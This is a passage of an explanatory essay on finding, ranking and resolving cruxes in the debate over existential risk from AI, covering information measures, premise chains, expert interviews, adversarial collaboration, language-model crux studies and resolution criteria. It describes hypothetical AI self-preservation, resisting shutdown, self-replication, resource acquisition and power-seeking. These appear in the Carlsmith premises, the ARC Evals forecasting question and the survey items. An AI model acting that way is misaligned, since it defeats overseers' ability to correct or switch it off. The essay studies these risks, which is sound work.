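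The measure also handles red flags better than a fixed threshold does. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, gives some alarming event a 1% chance, and would raise their risk estimate to 1% if it occurred. The graded definition, with its 5% minimum, excludes this event. But the event has 1.8% of the sceptic's maximum VOI, nearly as much as the replication question had for the forecaster at 20%, because the tenfold increase in the estimate makes up for the low chance of seeing the event.

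Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the move from 15% to 18% has about nine times the raw VOI. The move from 0.1% to 0.2% scores higher only when VOI is expressed as a percentage of the person's starting entropy, at 4.9% against 0.8%. That entropy is the maximum possible VOI, which is 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%. Because the second maximum is about 70 times as high, comparisons between sceptics and worried people should use the percentages.

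### How much closer two people expect to come

A question can be informative for both people and do nothing for their disagreement, because they may move in parallel. The value of discrimination (VOD) therefore compares how far apart they are now with how far apart they would be, on average, after learning the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the distance with a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no question with probabilities a and b, it simplifies to

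D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

This measure adds together the improvement in logarithmic score that each person would expect from switching to the other's probability, if the other were right. It equals the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so it depends on both percentage points and ratios.

The two people usually disagree about P(C), so the calculation needs a compromise. Rosenberg and colleagues convert both probabilities to odds, multiply them and take the square root. If q is the resulting probability, then

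VOD = D(now) − [q D(if C) + (1 − q) D(if ¬C)]

For Alice and Bob, D is now 0.71. It would fall to zero if the growth came, since both would be at 90%, and to 0.005 if it didn't. Their probabilities for the growth, 1% and 44%, combine to about 8%, so the expected D once they know whether it came is less than 0.005. Finding out would therefore eliminate 99.3% of their disagreement on average.

A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, which is expected to narrow the gap. Blake and Yael's question is a weak example. Their P(C) values of 15% and 31.5% combine to 22.17%, and D falls from 0.493 to an average of 0.466, a reduction of just over 5%. A positive finding would raise both estimates and leave them further apart, at 0.22% and 30.5%, while a negative one would lower both and bring them closer, at 0.196% and 19.4%. The question is convergent because a negative finding is more likely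 and would make Yael less worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into percentage points and report that the expected gap is 21.48 points, down from 22.7. They seem to have made a small mistake, because their answer comes from taking 5.35% off 22.7 points, but they calculated that 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points (22.17% of 30.3 plus 77.83% of 19.2), a reduction of one point rather than 1.2. This doesn't affect their ranking of questions, which uses the logarithmic scores.

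### Each expects the other to move

The choice of P(C) matters more than that slip. Neither Blake nor Yael believes the compromise figure of 22.17%. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.69 points, so Yael expects the test to leave today's gap of 22.70 almost unchanged. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is about 20.9 points, so Blake expects the test to reduce their disagreement by about 1.8 points.

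Neither Yael nor Blake has any reason to concede in advance, because each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average. If either expected to end up higher, their estimate should already be higher. But Blake thinks the reassuring result is more likely than Yael does, so Blake expects Yael's estimate to fall. Yael thinks the worrying result is more likely than Blake does, so Yael expects Blake's estimate to rise, though only from 0.200% to 0.204%.

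In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove a general version of this. Suppose two people start with different probabilities for an event but agree on how likely each possible piece of evidence would be if the event were coming and if it weren't. Each then expects new evidence, on average, to move the other person's probability towards their own starting probability. Each expects more informative evidence to move the other person further, though not past that point. Both also expect the gap to shrink on average, even though a particular result may widen it. The theorem's technical conditions always hold when the question is whether something happens or not.

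Rosenberg and colleagues used the same idea to look for possible bets. They recalculated each group's VOI using the other group's P(C) to show how much the others expected them to learn. On the ARC Evals question, the sceptics' median VOI was 0.00000076 with their own probabilities and about 120 times as high, 0.000091, with the worried group's. Because the worried group expected the sceptics to be surprised, the two sides could at least bet on the test result, whatever they thought it implied about extinction.

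### Questions that would widen the gap

A question with a negative VOD is a divergent crux. The strongest one in the project was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI had halved. Riley, a worried participant, put the risk at 30% and gave a 20% chance that the researchers would change their minds. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion, gave the change of mind a 1% chance, and would keep that risk estimate either way.

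Riley's 20% and Claire's 1% for P(C) combine to just under 5%, so by far the most likely outcome is that the researchers don't change their minds, Riley becomes more worried and the gap grows. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 33.1 points, apparently using the same shortcut as before, while direct weighting gives 32.9. The expected gap is 33.6 points using Claire's P(C) alone and 30 points, the same as today's gap, using Riley's.

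Riley is more worried than Claire overall, but also thinks the researchers are more likely to become less worried. Their disagreement about C therefore contributes −1.8 points to the gap between them, offsetting part of their larger disagreement on other points. If Claire persuaded Riley that the researchers would never change their minds, Riley's estimate would move further from Claire's.

Kartik and colleagues' theorem shows that this can't happen to two people who read the evidence in the same way. On Riley's numbers, the researchers are 2.4 times as likely to change their minds in a world that escapes catastrophe as in one that doesn't, while on Claire's they are equally likely to in either. When a crux is divergent, the pair should therefore leave C alone for now and ask why one of them thinks it is informative. Here, it is fairly clearly because Riley trusts these researchers' judgement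 about AI and Claire doesn't.

### A limit on low estimates

Someone whose estimate is very low can't consistently think a large increase is likely. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% thinks there is a chance r of being at 1% or higher by 2030. Today's estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later ones, and none of those can be below zero. The later estimates of 1% or more contribute at least r × 1% to that average, so r can't exceed 10%. It can reach 10% only if the sceptic would fall to zero in every other case. By the same reasoning, the chance of reaching 25% can't exceed 0.4%.

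During the project, one sceptic whose forecast started at 0.000001% thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing it over the next seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The participant immediately multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic" by their own account.

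A worried person can consistently give a much higher chance to a large change of mind. Someone at 25% can give up to a 75% chance of dropping to 0.1%, if they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. So when sceptics say that nothing in the next few years is likely to change their minds, they may just be reporting what a low estimate implies, and it would be unfair to call them closed-minded on that ground alone. A better test is to ask what observation would raise their estimate tenfold, and whether they really think the chance of seeing it is below 10%.

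The limit applies only to how much people can expect their own estimates to change. A worried person who gives the alarming observation a 60% chance can, without contradiction, expect the sceptic's estimate to change a lot.

### Why ideal reasoners would agree

These measures assume that two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that they can't under certain conditions. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities for everything (their priors) and then learn different things. Suppose also that their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The two probabilities must then be equal.

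A card game shows how hearing only another person's probability can change someone's mind. A dealer draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and asks Anna and Ben for the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. The dealer always tells Anna whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and tells Ben whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is the 9. Both know these rules. This time Anna hears "1–3" and says one third, while Ben hears "1–4" and says one half. After hearing Ben's answer, Anna still says one third. If the card were the 4, Anna would have been told "4–6" and would have known from Ben's answer that it was the 4, so she would now be certain. Ben therefore rules out the 4 and also says one third.

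*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people who exchange probability estimates may repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. Two perfectly rational people can therefore keep repeating their estimates, at least for a while.

They also show that agreement reached by exchanging probabilities can be worse than agreement reached by exchanging information. Suppose Anna and Ben each see a different one of two fair coin tosses and must estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say one half, so they agree at once, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare in a precise mathematical sense. If the coins were even slightly biased towards heads, Ben could work out from Anna's estimate what she had seen. Real people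 can't infer so much from a number, which is a good reason for them to exchange cruxes as well.

Forecasters whose estimates differ 250-fold must violate at least one of Aumann's conditions. In the Institute's project, the condition that fails seems to be identical priors, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about people who must each decide whether to act alone, singles out as problematic. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Priors in Aumann's sense also include beliefs about what a piece of evidence would show, so Riley and Claire's disagreement about the five researchers may also be a difference in priors. Ignorance of each other's figures is unlikely to be the main problem, since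 the participants discussed their forecasts for eight weeks and could summarize each other's arguments. Distrust probably adds to the disagreement, because the theorem requires each person to regard the other as rational, and the two groups put little weight on each other's analyses.

People with different priors will normally converge if they agree about how to read the evidence and see enough of it, but this can take a lot of evidence. A negative result from the testers would lower Yael's odds of catastrophe by about a fifth. Yael would need about sixteen independent results of that strength to get from 22.9% to 1%, and the question provides only one by 2030.

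## Finding candidate cruxes: premise trees, expert interviews and transcripts

Researchers can rank cruxes by their value of information and value of discrimination, but somebody has to think of the cruxes first. Two people in a double-crux conversation can consider only the cruxes that occur to them at the time. Researchers have made longer lists by splitting a claim into premises, interviewing experts, having opponents work together, and comparing what each side has already said in public.

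### Splitting the claim into premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), an early and detailed example for AI, splits the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help them | 65% |
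| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

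Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. A reader who thinks 5% is far too high or too low can point to the premise responsible. Each premise is a crux for Carlsmith, who would feel "a lot less worried" on learning that it was false.

The product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. The product is also sensitive to the probabilities chosen, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise.

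Suppose Maya and Tom disagree about whether an engineered pandemic will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. They can use such a chain to find their crux.

| Premise | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| A small group becomes able to make a pathogen that could do this | 80% | 90% |
| Someone releases it, if a group can make it | 10% | 20% |
| It kills a tenth of humanity, if someone releases it | 5% | 50% |
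| Product | 0.4% | 9% |

Tom's estimate is 22.5 times Maya's, the product of their ratios on the three premises (1.125 × 2 × 10). The factor of 10 comes from whether vaccines, quarantines and other defences would contain the outbreak, so they should debate that premise. If Maya adopted Tom's 50% for it, her overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to 4%. If she instead adopted his 90% for the pathogen becoming possible, her estimate would rise only to 0.45%.

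Their disagreement could have been spread more evenly across the premises. Suppose two people fill in a six-premise chain and arrive at 0.1% and 25%. If each person gives all six premises the same probability, the sceptic's is about 32% and the worried person's is about 79%. They then differ by a factor of 2.5 on every premise, and settling any one of them would only reduce the overall gap from 250-fold to 100-fold.

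### How long chains distort the answer

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put his overall chance at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

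Yudkowsky thinks people rarely imagine how different the world would look if the earlier stages had happened. A Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was judging in August. People also overlook routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% will put any ten-stage event at 11% or lower, even if it is nearly certain. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a motive to list more stages.

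Carlsmith discusses the same biases and tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The match is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith was used to the longer version and was trying to keep the numbers consistent. Carlsmith also warns that merging premises can hide how many separate things have to happen.

Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that listing the steps makes a forecaster think them through, and that businesses get fairly good results when they estimate sales this way. On Kaufman's Facebook page, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. These are fair points, although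 a business can measure how many customers complete each step, and nobody can do that for extinction. The formula is correct, so any error must come from the probabilities or from missing routes. Forecasters can check for such errors by also estimating the outcome directly and investigating any large mismatch with the product.

The opposite bias is possible too. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares argues that many separate things must all go right for humanity to survive, and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Soares anticipates the objection that this is the same fallacy in reverse, and accepts that some successes could replace others. For instance, a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination between countries.

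Correlation between premises can greatly change the overall probability. Suppose survival needs three things to go right and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 12.5%. But suppose all three depend on whether the people in charge are competent, and there is a 50% chance that they are. Each thing has a 90% chance of going right under competent people and a 10% chance under incompetent ones. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of survival is now about 36%.

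Carlsmith's chain leads to catastrophe only if every premise holds, while Soares's leads to survival only if everything goes right. People who prefer different chains probably disagree about what will happen by default, and they would benefit from debating that before assigning any probabilities.

### A map that anyone can fill in

A tree can avoid favouring either default if its branches cover every possibility. Sean Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a website built this way by a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The team wanted a structure that people with any view could accept, so they used only splits that are true by definition. The map first separates worlds in which AI makes the catastrophe more likely from worlds in which it doesn't. It then divides the first group by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. If it comes from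 one, further branches separate AIs that have an internal model of the danger from those that don't, and AIs that expect the danger from those that cause it by mistake.

Users choose the catastrophe and the number of years, then enter their own probabilities. Dividing up the possibilities also changed some of the team's views. They had hardly considered that a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI might cause a disaster by mistake, and now think this considerably more likely than they did.

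Two users can compare their answers with a crux analysis. For every branch, the website calculates how far each person's overall probability would move towards the other's if they adopted the other's figure. In Herrington's example, one person puts the chance of catastrophe if several AIs are involved at 10%, and the other puts it at 15%. Adopting the other's figure would move the first person's overall probability 2.2 percentage points closer to the second's, and the second's 2.4 points closer to the first's. Agreeing on one branch can also push two people's overall probabilities further apart, as with Riley and Claire.

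The website also offers a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much a small change in each probability would change one person's result. The premise with the highest sensitivity can differ from the one identified by the crux analysis. In the invented pandemic example, raising the chance of a release by one percentage point would raise Tom's estimate by 0.45 points, while raising the chance of mass death by one point would raise it by only 0.18. Tom's result is therefore most sensitive to his figure for a release, although most of his disagreement with Maya is about mass death. In a simple chain, the premise a person considers least likely always has the highest sensitivity, regardless of other people's estimates.

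Users can also load worldviews attributed to prominent people. An AI estimated these from public statements, and the people haven't endorsed them, so any crux found between two of these worldviews is a guess.

Several readers complained that the map left out what they cared about. Two of them thought it made little difference to the risk whether a dangerous AI has a model of the catastrophe. They would have asked instead how fast AI will improve, whether today's alignment techniques will keep working, or whether governments will agree to a ban. A member of the team replied that a structure meant for everyone will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for cruxes, because a logically perfect split can have nothing to do with why two people disagree.

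### Asking experts what they would watch for

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built trees from events observable within a few years or decades. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, each for about an hour. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then suggested events that would change that estimate a lot and that they considered at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier event had happened. For each event they selected, they estimated the chance of extinction if it occurred.

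Most interviews followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs, at first with fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070. Interviewees who expected rapid progress found these dates too late, so the interviewers let people choose their own. To avoid wasting the experts' time, the interviewers didn't ask them to draft exact wording, and the institute's staff later turned the notes into 75 forecasting questions. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems somewhere will have seriously restricted people's lives, for example by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

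Eight superforecasters who were sceptical about AI risk spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones. McCaslin and colleagues compared the results with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews had on average nine times the value of information. The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

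Some of this advantage comes from filtering. The researchers had mostly kept interview questions that did well in the one-minute round, but they had no such filter for the popular ones. As a check, they kept two questions chosen at random from the worse half of their list. These ranked 13th and 20th out of 23, among the popular questions. So the interviews produced some very good questions and many ordinary ones, and the quick forecasts helped to separate them. With only eight people, one strong opinion could raise a question's average, as happened with the question about restrictions on people's lives.

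The two camps seemed to want different evidence. Experts learned a lot from questions about whether AI developers had succeeded at alignment, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. Guessing what another person would find informative also proved hard. Five people who had worked closely with worried experts chose questions on their behalf, but the experts found these no more informative than the rest. Anyone preparing a debate should therefore ask the debaters which questions they would find informative.

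The list also reflects which experts were interviewed. Of the 21, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. Worried people describing warning signs are a good source of events that might alarm a sceptic, but an interviewer would have to ask them directly what would reassure them. McCaslin and colleagues found the process very laborious, and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

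### Opponents working together

In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents look for the decisive question together. The first explicit one seems to be a 1988 project by Latham, Erez and Locke, according to *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). Two teams had obtained very different results on whether it helps people to take part in setting their own goals, so the opponents designed new experiments together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later championed the method as a replacement for the usual journal exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. The largest such project, COGITATE, tests two theories of consciousness against each other and published its first experiment in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to AI risk in a 2023 project that gathered about 250 ideas for cruxes.

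These projects needed an experiment or an event that could count against one side. Many disputes about existential risk have neither, at least not yet. McQueen, a philosopher, and Müller, a physicist, propose a five-step procedure for such cases, in which one person defends a theory and the other criticizes it. Suppose Maya defends the theory that very capable AI will seek power over people by default, and Tom is the critic:

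1. They identify the theory's weak points and agree on what argument or evidence would be enough to change their minds.
2. Tom states the strongest version of the theory in his own words and practises defending it, while Maya corrects his misunderstandings.
3. Tom develops objections, and Maya checks that they apply to the version they agreed on.
4. Maya answers using only ideas from existing publications that defend the theory. They repeat this step and the previous one as often as necessary.
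5. They finish when Tom concedes that the theory survives thanks to a new and non-obvious argument, or Maya concedes that it needs revision or new ideas.

The collaboration succeeds only if it produces insights that go well beyond the existing literature. If Maya can answer every objection with a standard reply, they have nothing to publish and Tom has to find better objections. Success doesn't require Maya to abandon the theory or Tom to stop doubting it. McQueen and Müller consider such changes of mind unrealistic in deep theoretical disputes.

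This condition gives both people a reason to work hard, but also to exaggerate how new their result is, since they judge it themselves and both want a publication. A neutral mediator, whom McQueen and Müller treat as optional, could help limit the exaggeration. So far the evidence consists of their own two projects. In one, McQueen defended a proposal that consciousness causes quantum states to collapse, while Müller questioned whether anyone could realistically test it. They worked through a very simple case with a mediator and found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms. In the other, they swapped roles and examined a theory of Müller's.

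For a debate about risk, the procedure's most useful result is probably the list of weak points both sides agree on. The procedure doesn't involve probabilities, so Maya and Tom would still have to work out how much revising the theory should change how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Transcripts and surveys

All these methods take a lot of participants' time. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead used language models to compare what guests had already said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined their results. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Comparing optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from different speakers produced 7,526 pairs with contradictory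 conclusions.

One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large population of well-behaved AIs could make a disaster recoverable, and whether humanity's past success with countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

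Across all the pairs, Koçak and colleagues counted "root" disagreements, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other one. Causal claims made up 40.1% of them, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. Speakers state many more current facts than forecasts, so the researchers also calculated that if every type of premise were equally contentious, forecasts would make up only 10.7% and current facts 38.6%. People who debate AI extinction therefore seem to disagree mostly about how things work and what will happen, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes evidence could settle the matter.

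Values could be under-counted, because speakers often leave them unstated. The models tried to fill in such gaps, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 reconstructed arguments, so the reconstructions seem faithful. But a root disagreement is not necessarily a crux. LeCun's argument reaches its conclusion by three separate routes, so he might concede the point about gradual progress and remain just as optimistic. The method only provides candidates, so somebody still has to ask the speakers which ones would change their minds.

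Surveys can also show which claims divide people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had a language model extract the main objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers and turned the most common into nine statements. Field then asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with each. The answers formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

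On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 for the statement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. For the statement that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, they averaged 3.7 and 3.4. This suggests that the off switch is a much better candidate for a crux between these groups than self-preservation. A debate about whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks would be even less useful, since 77% of all respondents agreed that they should.

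Field found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, correlated only weakly with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). People who are already worried may also read more about the subject. Short readings about AI risk hardly changed anyone's answers. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, and about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the averages for that group are very uncertain.

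### Can forecasters name their own cruxes?

People who list their cruxes at the start of a debate may be wrong about what their beliefs depend on. Nobody seems to have tested this properly with people, but *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested it with language models. The models made nine forecasts for each of 59 games in the American college basketball tournament and about 30 for each of 15 events from Metaculus. The researchers compared the forecasts in pairs, extracted factual questions on which the two differed, and treated these as the real cruxes. Separately, they asked a model to predict the cruxes.

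For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the predicted cruxes included whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts actually differed on matters such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. To measure the match, Reber and colleagues pooled up to 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. For the basketball games, 13.4% of the groups did, compared with 39.2% when they randomly shuffled the labels "predicted" and "real" among the same cruxes. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% before shuffling and 70.9% after.

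Results below the shuffled figure show that the predicted and real cruxes were largely about different things, not that the model would have done better by guessing. If the predicted cruxes were a fair sample of the real ones, shuffling the labels would make little difference. Asking for more specific cruxes closed about a third of the gap for the basketball games, but only because the shuffled figure fell. Extracting cruxes from the written reasoning in a single finished forecast worked much better than predicting them in advance, at 18.8% against 25.1% for the games and 48.5% against 44.0% for the events.

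*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find questions whose answers would change other people's beliefs. The researchers gave eight models recent news and 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each Polymarket question, a model had to propose a narrower question that would resolve within a particular 30-day period. They measured how much the market's probability changed around the time the answer to the narrower question became known. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. The average was 0.007 bits for a randomly chosen moment (50% to about 55%) and 0.129 bits for the best moment in hindsight (50% to about 71%).

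Small differences in wording had large effects on a question's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, the market question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. One model proposed asking whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another whether they would arrest and charge one. The first question scored 0.135 bits when police made arrests. The second scored 0.002 because the charges came four days later, when the market had already reacted to the arrests.

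These results may not apply to human debaters, for several reasons. Repeated forecasts by one model differ partly by chance, which may be impossible to predict. Two people who have disagreed about extinction for years have stable reasons, which they have often had to explain to critics. A debater can also ask the opponent what would change their mind and follow up on the answer. The basketball and Metaculus tests mostly used small models, and for the Metaculus events the model that predicted the cruxes saw only the wording of the question, while the forecasting model could search the web. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so the model may have found the few that mattered most even if it missed others. In CruxBench, more capable models scored higher, so newer ones will probably do better.

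Still, the experts' colleagues in the Conditional Trees project also failed to predict which questions the experts would find informative, and people may not be much better at predicting which questions they themselves would find informative. To test this directly, two opponents could list their cruxes, write out their full reasoning separately, and then check whether the points where the two texts conflict appear on either list. Debaters could do the same as a precaution, since it takes only an hour or two of writing.

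## Agreeing on what would settle a crux

A crux can settle a disagreement only if both people will recognize the answer when they see it. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, which specify the event, its minimum size, the deadline, the source of evidence, the judge, and how to resolve unclear cases.

In their 2023 project on AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the world would see "transformative economic growth" by 2070. Their rules cover all six points.

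| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | The world economy grows extremely fast in a single year |
| Threshold | Inflation-adjusted output exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year since 1960 |
| Deadline | The end of 2070 |
| Source | World Bank figures |
| Judge | A panel of experts, if there are no World Bank figures |
| Unclear cases | Production on other planets counts, but production by AI outside human control doesn't |

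The threshold is relative to the highest earlier level of output because a plain growth rate would also count recoveries. If output fell by 20% one year and rose by 20% the next, it would still be 4% below its old peak. For the case of human extinction, the rules say forecasters must assume that one person of working age survives and produces one thing of minimal value, so that there is still an output to measure.

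### One question, clause by clause

The project's strongest convergent crux was harder to judge. Blake, the sceptic, and Yael, the worried participant, were answering this question when they gave the numbers that illustrated the value of discrimination. They estimated the chance that ARC Evals (now METR), or "a project with similar objectives", would conclude by December 31, 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

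The testers must reach their conclusion by the deadline. If METR announced in January 2031 that models had been able to do all this since 2029, the answer would still be no.

ARC Evals changed its name within months of the study, so it was wise to allow for "a project with similar objectives". Either researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or a comparable group that the organizers choose will decide which projects are similar enough.

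"Conclude" means there is credible evidence of the finding, such as a published paper, an official project report or a reliable news story. A "no" should therefore reassure a worried person only if the models lack the abilities, but it could also mean that nobody tested the best models or that the testers kept their results private.

The criteria leave open whether a single model must have all three abilities. They also set a fairly low bar for each one:

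- For replication, a model only has to produce a detailed and executable plan for copying itself without direct human help. It doesn't have to carry the plan out.
- For resources, it must be able to obtain what it needs to run and replicate. There is no minimum amount, so a small rented server might be enough.
- For deactivation, it must be able to resist attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. The attempts could come from one careless user or from a government.

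Another rule accepts tests that closely simulate real-world conditions, which weakens the "in the wild" requirement. The testers decide what counts as "effective". If several projects disagree, a panel tries to determine the majority view.

Participants noticed the gaps. A sceptic with the alias James objected that models might have the abilities only in a "Yes, but only barely" form, and might never use them in the real world. Wesley, from the worried group, said his forecast varied "massively" with what counted as resisting shutdown. He also asked "Who's judging" whether peer-reviewed papers show AI models pursuing sub-goals such as acquiring resources, and called his forecast on that question "essentially meaningless" without an answer.

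Vague criteria can also make people appear to disagree about what a finding would mean when they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with pointing out that a sceptic may imagine a trivial "yes", where a model meets the criteria only technically, while a worried person imagines a grave one, where a model defies powerful governments. Suppose two people agree that a trivial yes would leave the risk of catastrophe at 10% and a grave one would raise it to 40%. One thinks a yes has a 90% chance of being trivial, so their estimate of the risk given a yes is 13%. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of being grave, so their estimate is 37%. Their estimates differ only because they expect different kinds of yes, and they would agree on the risk once they saw which kind had occurred.

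They can avoid this by splitting the question in two. The first question is whether a model will do these things in a test with its safeguards switched off. The second is whether a model will stay running for a week outside its developer's control while the developer tries to stop it. Each person would give a separate estimate for each question.

Earlier in the project, participants had answered a shorter version of the question that named only ARC Evals. The worried group's median probability of a yes fell from 40% on that version to 25% on the full one, while the sceptics' stayed at 1%. The full version also counted similar projects, which should have made a yes more likely, but its rule about realistic tests should have made one less likely. Participants also spent about an hour on the full version and only ten minutes on the short one, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the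 wording.

### A near miss

Even a clear criterion can exclude an event that seems to be just what the forecasters had in mind. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030.

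On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

Anyone who had doubted that a government would ever step in learned a lot that day, although the official answer didn't change. But the institute had a reason for its ruling. Some forecasters had expected a restriction to come late because governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it. The order fits that prediction fairly well, so counting it as a yes would have marked these forecasters wrong on a point they had got right.

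Two debaters can list in advance the events most likely to fall just short of their agreed criterion and write down how much each one would change their minds. They then learn something from an event whether or not it meets the criterion.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had long disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. In November 2021 they chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students, as the test for a bet. Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three hard problems, and each problem is worth seven points.

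Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the normal time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to raise the figure and, when he didn't, treated it as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 unless that year's mix of topics made problem 3 a better choice. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

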